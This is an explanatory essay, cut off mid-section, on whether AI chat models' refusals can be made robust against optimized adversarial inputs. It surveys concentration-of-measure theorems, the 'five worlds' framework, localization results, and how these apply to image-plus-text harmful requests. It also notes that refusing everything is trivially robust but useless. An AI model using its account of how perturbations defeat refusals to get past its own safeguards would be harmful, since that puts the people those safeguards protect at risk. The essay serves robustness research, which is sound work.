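# Whether Robust Refusals Are Computationally Impossible or Merely Unsolved

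## What a robust refusal is, and five reasons why models might lack one

Developers train AI chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. These refusals hold up fairly well when someone states a harmful purpose plainly, but badly against optimized inputs. An optimized input is a text or image found by a search procedure that tries changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Models that read images are especially exposed, because an image is a long list of numbers and a computer can adjust each one slightly. A refusal is robust if such a search fails to defeat it.

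The weakness is older than chat models. Researchers encountered it in spam filters in the early 2000s. Christian Szegedy and colleagues later found pairs of images that people could not tell apart but a neural network labelled differently, as *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) recounts. Researchers then proposed many defences, and attackers broke many of them. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) still describes robustness for modern large-scale systems as "far from reach".

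Robust decisions may be mathematically impossible, either for every model or for every model that a real computer could train. Or they may be possible, and nobody has found the method yet. Theorists have proved results that support each side, but nearly all concern simple classifiers rather than chat models, so much depends on the definitions.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

A classifier is a function that gives each input one of a few labels. To apply the theorems to refusals, we can treat the model as a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "comply", and suppose that every input has a correct label. Developers have taken a similar approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older refusal training as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model complies fully if the prompt is safe and declines if it is not.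 Evaluators often score models the same way. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts the share of harmful requests that a model refuses as its recall, and its refusals of harmless requests as false positives.

Still, the harm is in the text a model writes. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for exactly the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. The OpenAI team took this as a sign that training on the prompt's apparent intent is brittle, and for GPT-5 they graded the answer instead. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, multiplied by a score for how helpful it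 is, so an answer that gives away a little harmful detail loses a little of the reward.

Harm on such a scale has no natural dividing line. One can still choose a threshold and ask whether an answer exceeds it, which restores a yes-or-no test, with "complies" replaced by "writes something worse than the threshold". A model can also answer the same prompt differently on two tries, whereas the theorems mostly assume that one input gets one decision. Yuan and colleagues graded four answers to each prompt, probably for this kind of reason.

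A model can also be robust by refusing everything. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on training an assistant with feedback from another model, notes that an assistant answering every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. A robustness figure therefore means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype filter placed around a model withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused far too much. An updated version showed similar robustness on synthetic tests and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a successor that is more robust and refuses harmless queries much less often. Engineering can therefore improve the tradeoff between answering harmful requests and refusing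 harmless ones, at least over the range that Anthropic tested.

### Measuring how close the errors are

Call an input ordinary if it comes from the distribution of inputs that the model normally meets. The perturbation radius, r, is how far the attacker may move it, in some stated distance. An adversarial example is an input within that radius of an ordinary one that the model gets wrong. For a classifier f, an ordinary input x with correct label y, and a change z no longer than r, two quantities matter:

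- boundary volume: the probability that some z gives f(x + z) ≠ f(x);
- robust error: the probability that some z gives f(x + z) ≠ y.

Boundary volume is the share of ordinary inputs that lie within distance r of the boundary between the two decisions, where r is how far an attacker can move an input. It includes these inputs whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) note in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that robust error is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error. This is because if the classifier is right about x and no decision boundary lies within r of x, it gives the right label everywhere the attacker can reach from x.

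Suppose an input is 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier refuses when their sum is positive. A typical input has length about 100. With r = 0.1, the attacker can flip the decision on about 8% of inputs, so if the classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs without an attack, its robust error is at most 9%. With r = 1, the attacker can flip the decision on about 68% of inputs, even though r is only about 1% of a typical input's length. Spread evenly, a move of that size changes each number by 0.01, which nobody would notice in an image.

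The sum gives a well-behaved classifier. Suppose the classifier instead refused when the product of the first 100 numbers was positive. Changing the sign of any one of them would then flip the decision, so about 55% of inputs would lie within 0.01 of the boundary, compared with 0.8% for the sum. Lange and Vasilyan use products of this kind to show that a standard learning method, which outputs functions built from polynomials, does not guarantee robustness even when it is accurate.

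Distance is harder to define for text than for images, where the choice is easy if somewhat arbitrary, because changing one word may leave a text's meaning intact or change it completely. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping paraphrases with the same intent and checking whether a small rewording flips the model from accepting to rejecting. This test is sensible, but it is very different from the geometry in most of the theorems. People who attack chat models also don't have to stay close to an ordinary request, since they can write anything they like, at any length.

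### What counts as a successful attack

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, h for the model's decision and c for the correct one. Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by what h(x′) is compared with:

- the decision changes: h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- the decision is wrong at the new point: h(x′) ≠ c(x′);
- the decision differs from the original label: h(x′) ≠ c(x).

These definitions agree when the model is right about x and the small change doesn't alter the correct answer. Adding faint noise to a photograph that accompanies a harmful request meets the second condition, because the request is as harmful as before. Rewording often doesn't, because changing a word or two can make a harmful request harmless. A good model should then change its decision, but under the definitions that compare h(x′) with the old decision or the old label, that change counts as a failure.

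Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give the extreme case in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. A parity function's answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer. Even a perfect classifier for parity therefore has a robust error of 100% when judged against the original label, but 0% when judged against the correct label for the changed input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that when the radius grows to cover the whole space, the best classifier by the original-label standard is a constant function, while the best by the other standard is the true function. Applied to refusals, the original-label standard therefore rewards refusing everything or refusing nothing once the radius is large enough.

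More dangerously, a classifier can also look robust under one of these definitions and be easy to attack under another. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "say yes if all of these bits are 1", with every input equally likely. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. Changing the learned rule's decision takes about 50 flipped bits on average, but reaching an input that it gets wrong takes at most 6. Those flips change the correct answer while the learned rule's answer stays the same, as when someone edits a harmless request into a harmful one and the model still complies. A definition that counts only changed decisions does not count this as a failure.

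Theorems that sound alike may therefore prove different things. If an attack means a changed decision, a proof that attacks always exist can ignore which decision is correct. If it means a wrong decision at the new point, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, so an impossibility proof has to start from a classifier that already makes some mistakes. Under this second definition, robustness can also require knowledge that the data do not contain. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine two possible true rules, one copying the first bit of the input and the other copying the second, with data in which those two bits always match. No number of examples reveals which rule is true. When an attacker flips one of the bits, the rules give different answers, so whatever the learner chose will do badly against at least one of them. The impossibility result is valid, but it concerns inputs that occur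 only when an attacker makes them.

### Feasible computation, and two defences

All three definitions concern whether a bad input exists, but an attacker still has to find one. Training a robust model is also a search. Theorists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A problem is computationally intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

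This is a crude standard. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. An intractability proof describes how running time grows with input size, so it doesn't necessarily settle what happens at one particular size. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) give a similar warning about their own theorems in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*.

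Lange and colleagues summarize the two defenses people have mainly relied on in practice. The first, adversarial training, runs known attacks on each training example and penalizes the model whenever one succeeds. The model learns to resist those attacks, but a new kind may still get through. The second, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote over the model's decisions. Lange and colleagues picture the weak spots as tiny islands of wrong answers, so small that random noise seldom lands on one even though an attacker can find them deliberately. The vote averages the islands away and gives a provable radius of safety. But it can also average away real detail. If the correct answer is "refuse" only inside a band much thinner than the noise, the vote will erase the band.

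### Five possible worlds

In May 2018 Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known classification algorithm was vulnerable. That November Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, in which someone could hand over a robust classifier that nobody could afford to run. Degwekar and colleagues arranged the result as five worlds:

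1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but every one is too slow to run.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data.
4. A fast robust classifier exists and the data suffice, but learning it takes too much computation.
5. Fast robust classifiers can be learned from modest data in reasonable time, and at worst we are missing the algorithm.

Here, a classifier is robust if, for at least 99% of ordinary inputs of each class, it gives the original label to every point within the radius. The May 2018 paper leaves the percentage open. Both that paper and Degwekar and colleagues open with a definition based on whether the classifier is wrong at the new point, but their formal definitions use the original label.

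For natural image classification, the main evidence against world 1 is that faint noise rarely causes people to make mistakes. People also answer quickly, which is evidence against world 2. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to refusals. Speckles in an attached photo would not confuse a person reading a request for a bomb recipe, but people can be persuaded to do things they should refuse. Bubeck and colleagues argue against world 3 on the grounds that, under fairly broad assumptions, a robust classifier needs relatively few examples if one exists. They favoured world 4, and constructed a task that is easy to learn but, for a large class of algorithms, intractable to learn robustly. Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks for worlds 2 and 4 but were still optimistic. They proved that any task in world 4, under their strict definition of "hard to learn", would yield a one-way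 function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert and is the minimal ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification yielded one.

A theorem that places some task in world 4 proves that such tasks exist, but not that refusals are among them. The world depends on the radius as well as the task, so AI as a whole does not belong to any one world. The same refusal might be in world 5 against faint noise and in world 1 against an attacker who is allowed to repaint half the image.

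"Impossible" in the strict sense describes only world 1. In worlds 2 and 4, robustness is impossible for anyone with realistic computers, usually assuming that some other problem is hard. Current impossibility claims about chatbots need to be sorted among these three worlds. In world 3, robustness is possible but takes a lot of resources. "Unsolved" describes world 5. The long record of broken defences does little to tell the worlds apart, because a researcher in world 4 and a researcher in world 5 who has not yet had the right idea would both see one defence fail after another.

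## Concentration of measure: when every classifier has errors nearby

The main mathematical case for world 1, in which no robust classifier exists, comes from geometry. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every point lies close to any set that is not very small, a property called concentration of measure. If a model's errors form such a set, nearly every input is close to an error, regardless of the model's architecture or training. In 2018, four groups used this idea to prove theorems about classifiers. The proofs are sound, but researchers dispute whether real inputs are distributed in the way the proofs require.

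### Bell-curve images, step by step

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose each number were drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, although real images are not distributed this way. The length of the list, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, would nearly always be close to 388.

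An input's position along any single direction is a weighted sum of those 150,528 numbers, with weights whose squares add up to 1, so it also follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Inputs sit about 388 units from the centre, but along any one direction they typically differ from each other by only a unit or two, and the whole argument depends on this difference in scale.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and these are exactly the inputs whose position along some direction is below −2.33. Half of all inputs have a position below 0, so at least half lie within 2.33 of an error. That distance is 0.6% of an input's typical length. A move of that size, spread evenly, changes each number in the image by about 0.006.

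Errors in any other shape would be at least as easy to reach. Among all regions with a given probability, a flat cut grows most slowly when one extends it by the same distance in every direction. Mathematicians proved this in the 1970s as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality ("Gaussian" is the technical name for bell-curve data), and Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made it their main tool. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a bell-curve number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse lookup. If the error region has probability p, the probability that an input lies within distance r of it is at least

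Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

For p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so r = 2.33 gives Φ(0), or 50%, and r = 4.65 gives 99%. If the same errors were split evenly between the two ends of the direction, half of all inputs would lie within 1.90 of an error instead of 2.33.

Random noise would reveal almost none of these nearby errors, so finding them requires searching for the right direction. A random move of length 2.33 shifts the input by only about 0.006 along the one direction that matters, which leaves the error rate at about 1%.

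The obvious remedy is to make fewer errors, but it buys very little distance:

| Error rate | Radius within which half of all inputs have an error | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 9.26 | 2.4% |

The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/p. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, roughly doubles the distance. For the distance to reach a tenth of an input's typical length, the error rate would have to be about one in 10³²⁹, which is too low for any test to confirm.

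The inequality forces little robust error at small radii. With a 1% error rate and r = 0.1, it only requires the robust error to be at least 1.3%. Researchers later found fast algorithms for learning robust classifiers on Gaussian data. The inequality also forces no robust error when p is exactly zero, because there is then no error region for inputs to be near.

The second escape fails, however, if any change of decision counts as an attack, because the inequality then applies to the inputs that receive the other decision. The rule described earlier, which refuses when the sum of the numbers is positive, had 68% of inputs within distance 1 of its boundary, the smallest share possible for a rule that gives each decision to half of all inputs. When a rule makes one decision less often than the other, the minimum share is higher among inputs that receive the rarer decision, which for a chat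 model in ordinary use is refusal. If a model refuses 1% of Gaussian inputs and accepts the rest, at least 95% of the inputs it refuses lie within distance 1 of one that it accepts.

### Theorems that need a few errors to start from

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, uses a task simple enough to work out completely. The classifier is given a point on one of two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and has to tell which sphere the point is on.

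The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no mistakes, and they then searched for points it would misclassify. Starting from a random point, the search took small steps in whichever direction most raised the network's loss, and after each step it returned to the same sphere so that the correct answer never changed. It found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

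Their theorem explains why. A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is close to a Gaussian cloud shrunk by a factor of √n, so the distances in the table above shrink by the same factor. For any classifier with error rate p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in ten million, this limit is 0.23, and the network's 0.18 is most of the way there. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks on varying amounts of data, using three designs that ranged from a very simple one to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the maximum possible for that rate.

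An attack here means a wrong decision at the new point. The theorem's key assumption is that inputs cover the sphere evenly, but it also requires the classifier to make some errors. It doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and one is easy to write for this task because it only has to compare the input's length with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a less obvious construction. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther from everything. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2 turns the inner sphere into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small perturbation doesn't change that. The spheres task therefore belongs in world 5, although an experimenter who tried only standard networks might well have put it in world 1.

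A second, simpler network is perhaps more instructive than the theorem. Its decision boundary is always a stretched sphere, described by 500 stretch factors, and it makes no errors if every factor lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met this condition. With a million examples, 325 of the 500 factors ended up outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues still estimated its error rate at only about one in 10²⁰, because the wrong factors cancel out on a random input. An attacker can instead choose an input that lies entirely along one bad direction, where nothing cancels. The researchers also started the network from a perfect setting, which left no errors for an attacker to find, and trained it as usual. Errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss and a perfect setting doesn't have the lowest average loss.

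In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument from spheres to any distribution and any distance. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) is tiny even for small b. They proved that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

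If the theorem were false, at least half of all inputs would lie farther than b from every error. Because those inputs make up at least half of the distribution, all but a share α(b) of it lies within b of them. Errors make up more than α(b), so at least one error must lie within b of those inputs, which is a contradiction. Applying the same reasoning again, starting from the half already covered, extends the result from half of all inputs to nearly all of them.

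As before, an attack is a wrong decision at the new point, so the result does not apply to a perfect classifier. It assumes concentration, which many textbook distributions have, including Gaussians, spheres, cubes and random orderings. Any list of independent parts also has it when distance means the number of parts changed. This last case would cover prompts if their words were chosen independently. If a model erred on 1% of such prompts, each 1,000 words long, then changing at most 73 words would be enough to cause an error on half of all prompts, and changing at most 96 would be enough for 99%. But each word in a real prompt heavily constrains the next, so a theorem about independent words mostly concerns gibberish rather than real prompts.

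The theorem establishes only that a nearby error exists. Researchers later asked whether a fast algorithm can find it.

### Theorems that catch even a perfect classifier

To prove a theorem about images, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that images come from a smooth generator. A generator is a function that turns a short list of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, into an image, as image-making neural networks of the time did. It is smooth if a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the lists, and the generator's smoothness extends the result to the images.

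They count any change of decision as an attack. Suppose no single decision covers more than half of all images, and a move of length 1 in the list changes the image by at most L. Then at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that gets a different decision. The typical length of an image, after rescaling, is about √d, where d is the number of entries in the list. So 2L is small relative to a typical image when d is large and L is small, regardless of the number of pixels.

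This theorem applies even to a classifier with no errors, and to people. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if small changes to images really don't fool human vision, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator that takes a long list of random numbers as input. The theorem can therefore be read as a discovery about classifiers or as evidence about images, and people's robustness, though judged informally, favours the second reading.

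Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a generator to turn lists of 100 numbers into images like those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. By the theorem, changing an image by 10% of its length is enough to alter any classifier's decision on at least a quarter of images. For the ordinary networks they tested, 0.02% was enough. For a network hardened by adversarial training, it was 0.2%, fifty times below the limit. On photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36%, and changes of 0.4% to 1.4% were enough. Part of this gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness. When they measured distance between the generator's input lists instead of between images, the networks came within a factor of about 2.4 to 6.4 of the limit. Still, none of the tested classifiers came near the limit, so it can't be what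 makes them fail.

Under the same assumptions, if two classifiers agree on almost all images, then for most images some small perturbation changes both decisions. An attacker could therefore, in principle, develop an attack on a model they own and use it on one they don't.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. They placed images in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1, and counted an attack as successful if the altered image gets a label other than the original's class. Their assumption is that no class is packed too tightly. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of a perfectly even spread. If the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a different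 label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(This is the corrected exponent from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who traced a misprint in the original statement.)

With U = 1, a move of length 1 is enough to reach an error from 99.3% of the class, however accurate the classifier. The diagonal of the cube, for our 224 by 224 image, is 388. But U = 1 describes a class made of pure static. If the members of a class use only half of the range of each number, which is still extremely permissive, U is 2 to the power of 150,528. The formula then gives a negative probability, and so guarantees nothing, until ε exceeds about 182, nearly half of the diagonal. The strength of the result therefore depends on U, which in high dimensions can be enormous for ordinary reasons.

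Shafahi and colleagues knew this and illustrated it with a thought experiment using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on each side. Every digit is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The length of the image grows by the same factor, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. U rises just fast enough to cancel the advantage that the extra dimensions would otherwise give an attacker.

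Shafahi and colleagues then compared images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 pixel values each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes U smaller. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance.

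Researchers often limit the largest change to any single number in an image, and the cube theorem is nearly useless under that limit. A move of length 1 might change all 150,528 numbers by 0.0026 each, or change one number from 0 to 1, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

### How concentrated are real images?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, follows its account of the sphere result with the standard caveats that real images are not evenly spread over a sphere and that human perception doesn't match any simple distance. Both caveats are true, but images could still be concentrated without being evenly spread over a sphere, so whether they are concentrated has to be measured.

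In a first attempt on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that holds 1% of digits but lies, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times farther away than the network's errors were.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They look for a set of images that is large enough to match a given error rate but grows as little as possible when extended by the attacker's radius. Searching over all possible sets would not work, because with finitely many images some set would always seem to meet these criteria by chance, so they restrict the search to simple shapes. When the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the candidate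 set is everything outside a few dozen boxes drawn around dense clusters of images. When the total length of the change is limited, the candidate set is a union of balls. They choose the set on training images, check it on new ones, and prove that the estimate approaches the true concentration as the shapes become more complex and the number of images grows.

They compared their sets with some of the most robust trained classifiers of the time:

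| Data and attacker's limit | Best set found: error before and after attack | Trained classifier: error before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35%, then 8.28% | 1.20%, then 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length 1.5 | 1.08%, then 2.12% | 1.00%, then 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22%, then 29.21% | 12.70%, then 52.96% |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the set shows that concentration can't force a robust error much above 29% on a classifier with that ordinary error rate. It might force much less, because a better search could find a set that grows more slowly. The trained classifier failed on 53%, so something other than concentration accounts for the difference. A smaller starting set, containing 5.94% of CIFAR-10 images, grew only to 18.13%. Under a limit of 0.49 on total length, a set of 5.14% grew only to 5.83%. The trained classifier was close to the estimated limit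 only in the first MNIST row.

However, nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fill exactly the space outside 40 boxes, and Mahloujifar and colleagues say that finding one might be infeasible. So the measurements are good evidence against world 1 for these images at these radii, but they don't distinguish between the other four worlds.

Their data were also small images. Several groups have estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this work used only low-resolution images and did not examine how concentration changes when the same scene has more pixels.

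### Robust classifiers need tightly packed data

If spread-out data make robustness impossible, how tightly packed must the data be to make it possible? *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) answers much of this question. The paper calls data "concentrated" when most of it fits into a very small volume, which is close to the opposite of what the theorems above need. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localized".

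Pal and colleagues count an error when the classifier's decision on the altered input differs from the original label. They scale inputs to have length at most 1, and prove that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at radius ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). If the classes are balanced, every class must be similarly localized.

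An input that the classifier refuses is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the edge of the refusal region. In high dimensions, trimming a thin layer off a region removes nearly all of its volume. For example, a ball in 150,528 dimensions that loses 1% of its radius keeps about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of its volume. The safe inputs must fit into what remains, so if most of the class is safe, most of the class occupies almost none of the region's volume.

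Almost any data with structure meets this requirement in high dimensions, strict as it sounds. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, edges continue, and lighting varies smoothly. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably localized because people classify them robustly. This means a robust classifier exists, which is possible only if the data are localized. The argument is valid, but it is only as strong as its premise that people classify the data robustly. That premise holds well for dogs and cats under faint noise but is weaker for judgements that people themselves make unreliably.

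Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same tiny volume, so Pal and colleagues also require separation. Suppose each class has a small set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of each class falls within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ. It assigns each label to everything within ε of that class's set, with the overlaps removed.

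They also give an example on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved an impossibility result. One class sits inside a small cap around a pole, with its members' distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, which makes the impossibility bound vacuous. A single flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes. When the attacker can move inputs by 0.01, only the tenth of the first class nearest the cut and a negligible part of the second are at risk, so the robust error is about 5%. The example does not contradict the earlier theorem, because it violates the theorem's assumption.

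The constant in front of e^(−nε) in the necessary condition is the volume of the region that gets the label, so the condition is weak when that region fills most of the space. In an example from Pal and colleagues, 95% of the data are dogs and 5% are cats, and a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at any radius. This matters for refusals because a model that refuses everything is trivially robust in the same way. The paper's sufficient condition is more informative, but it only shows that a robust classifier exists and gives no general method for finding one.

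### More pixels, smaller changes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these ideas on larger images. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, along with pictures made by ten AI image generators, and shrank each one to several sizes. Shrinking changes the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same, and it avoids the artificial blocks created by enlarging MNIST images.

First they estimated how much volume each class occupies. They fitted a box around the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. If λ is positive, the volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. It also rose with resolution in the other two collections.

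With values like these, the cube theorem guarantees nothing at realistic radii. Its bound becomes positive only when the average squared change per number exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 for the small seed images and 0.93 for the larger ones. Each number lies between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.93 means nearly inverting a black-and-white picture. The attacks in the study used average squared changes of around 0.0001 or less.

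The exact values of λ are somewhat doubtful. The researchers had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed and needed more images than dimensions, so they made about 30,000 flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered versions. That is a small sample for a space with 27,648 dimensions, and a box drawn around a small sample can easily be too small. But the bound fails by such a wide margin that it would still fail after a large correction.

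Larger images were easier to attack, contrary to what one might expect. The researchers trained 192 networks, including some with adversarial training and some that cleaned up the image first, and attacked them at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. As resolution increased, the average squared change needed to succeed on 90% of images, measured for the most robust network at each size, fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

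The total length of a perturbation depends on the number of pixels as well as the average change per pixel. A 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many pixels as a 64 by 64 one. After accounting for this, the total length of the perturbation for the trained networks grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. This falls between no growth, which we would expect if concentration alone set the limit, and growth by a factor of 6.25, which we would expect if large images were just small ones with repeated pixels.

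There is also reason to doubt that the decline is a law of geometry. A developer could shrink each large image by averaging blocks of pixels and pass the result to the low-resolution classifier. Averaging never increases the average squared change, so the combination would withstand at least as much change per pixel as the small classifier, though with that classifier's somewhat lower accuracy. The best achievable robustness per pixel therefore can't fall much as resolution rises, and the fall in the experiments probably reflects how networks learn from large images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry together with the data, or the design of the networks.

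### When the theorems would bind a refusal

All these measurements concern digits, seeds, food and similar subjects. For a theorem to apply to refusals, harmful and harmless inputs would have to meet several conditions.

The theorems apply only when the right decision depends on the high-dimensional part of the input, and often it doesn't. If someone types a request for bomb-making instructions and attaches a picture, the model should refuse whatever the picture shows. A rule that ignored the picture in such cases would make no errors on any picture, so the theorems would not apply to it. Current models can be swayed by the attached image, but the theorems don't make this unavoidable. They become relevant when the picture is what makes the request harmful, for example when the text asks "how do I finish building this?" and the photograph shows a half-built weapon.

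Harmful pictures of that kind would also have to be spread thinly through the space, or lie very close to harmless ones. The image collections measured so far are localized, and photographs of weapons probably are too. It is less certain that harmful images are well separated from harmless ones. A seed and a pizza look different, but two photographs of the same laboratory bench might call for different decisions because of the label on one bottle. If many harmful inputs lie within twice the attacker's radius of harmless ones, the construction of Pal and colleagues no longer guarantees a robust rule, and world 1 becomes possible again. None of these studies measured the distance between harmful and harmless inputs.

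The theorems of Gilmer and of Mahloujifar and their colleagues also require the model to make some errors that an attacker can use, which means answering harmful requests. An attacker gains nothing from a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses. If the data are concentrated, making the useful errors rare gives little protection. Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful and the model answers 1% of those, so the probability that an ordinary input is such an error is one in 100,000. On Gaussian data, half of all inputs would still be within a distance of 4.26 of such an error, compared with 2.33 at a 1% error rate.

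The cube theorem applies to a class only if the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the cube, and nearly all of the cube is meaningless static. This favours the defender, because a model that refused any image that looked like static would assign most of the cube to refusal. The theorem would then apply to harmless pictures, which an attacker could alter so that the model refused them. That would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't release harmful information. The same defence wouldn't work against the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which is based on shares of realistic images, because a model that refused more than half of those would be of little use.

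Even if none of these conditions holds, refusals may not be safe. The theorems describe what happens when an attacker slightly changes a typical input. People who attack chat models don't have to stay close to a typical input, so a large average distance to the nearest error offers little protection against them.

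## Whether robustness needs more data than ordinary learning

In world 3, a fast robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs until their network classified essentially every training photograph correctly under attack. On new photographs, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% with one. A network that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones often needs more examples, and the researchers suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small to make a standard network robust.

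### One example or many

To show that such a shortage can occur, they constructed a task with two classes and a hidden pattern of n numbers, each about 1 in size. An input from the first class is the pattern plus random noise, and an input from the second is the pattern with every sign reversed, plus noise. The noise in each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which is a constant times n^(1/4). The attacker may change each number in an input by up to r.

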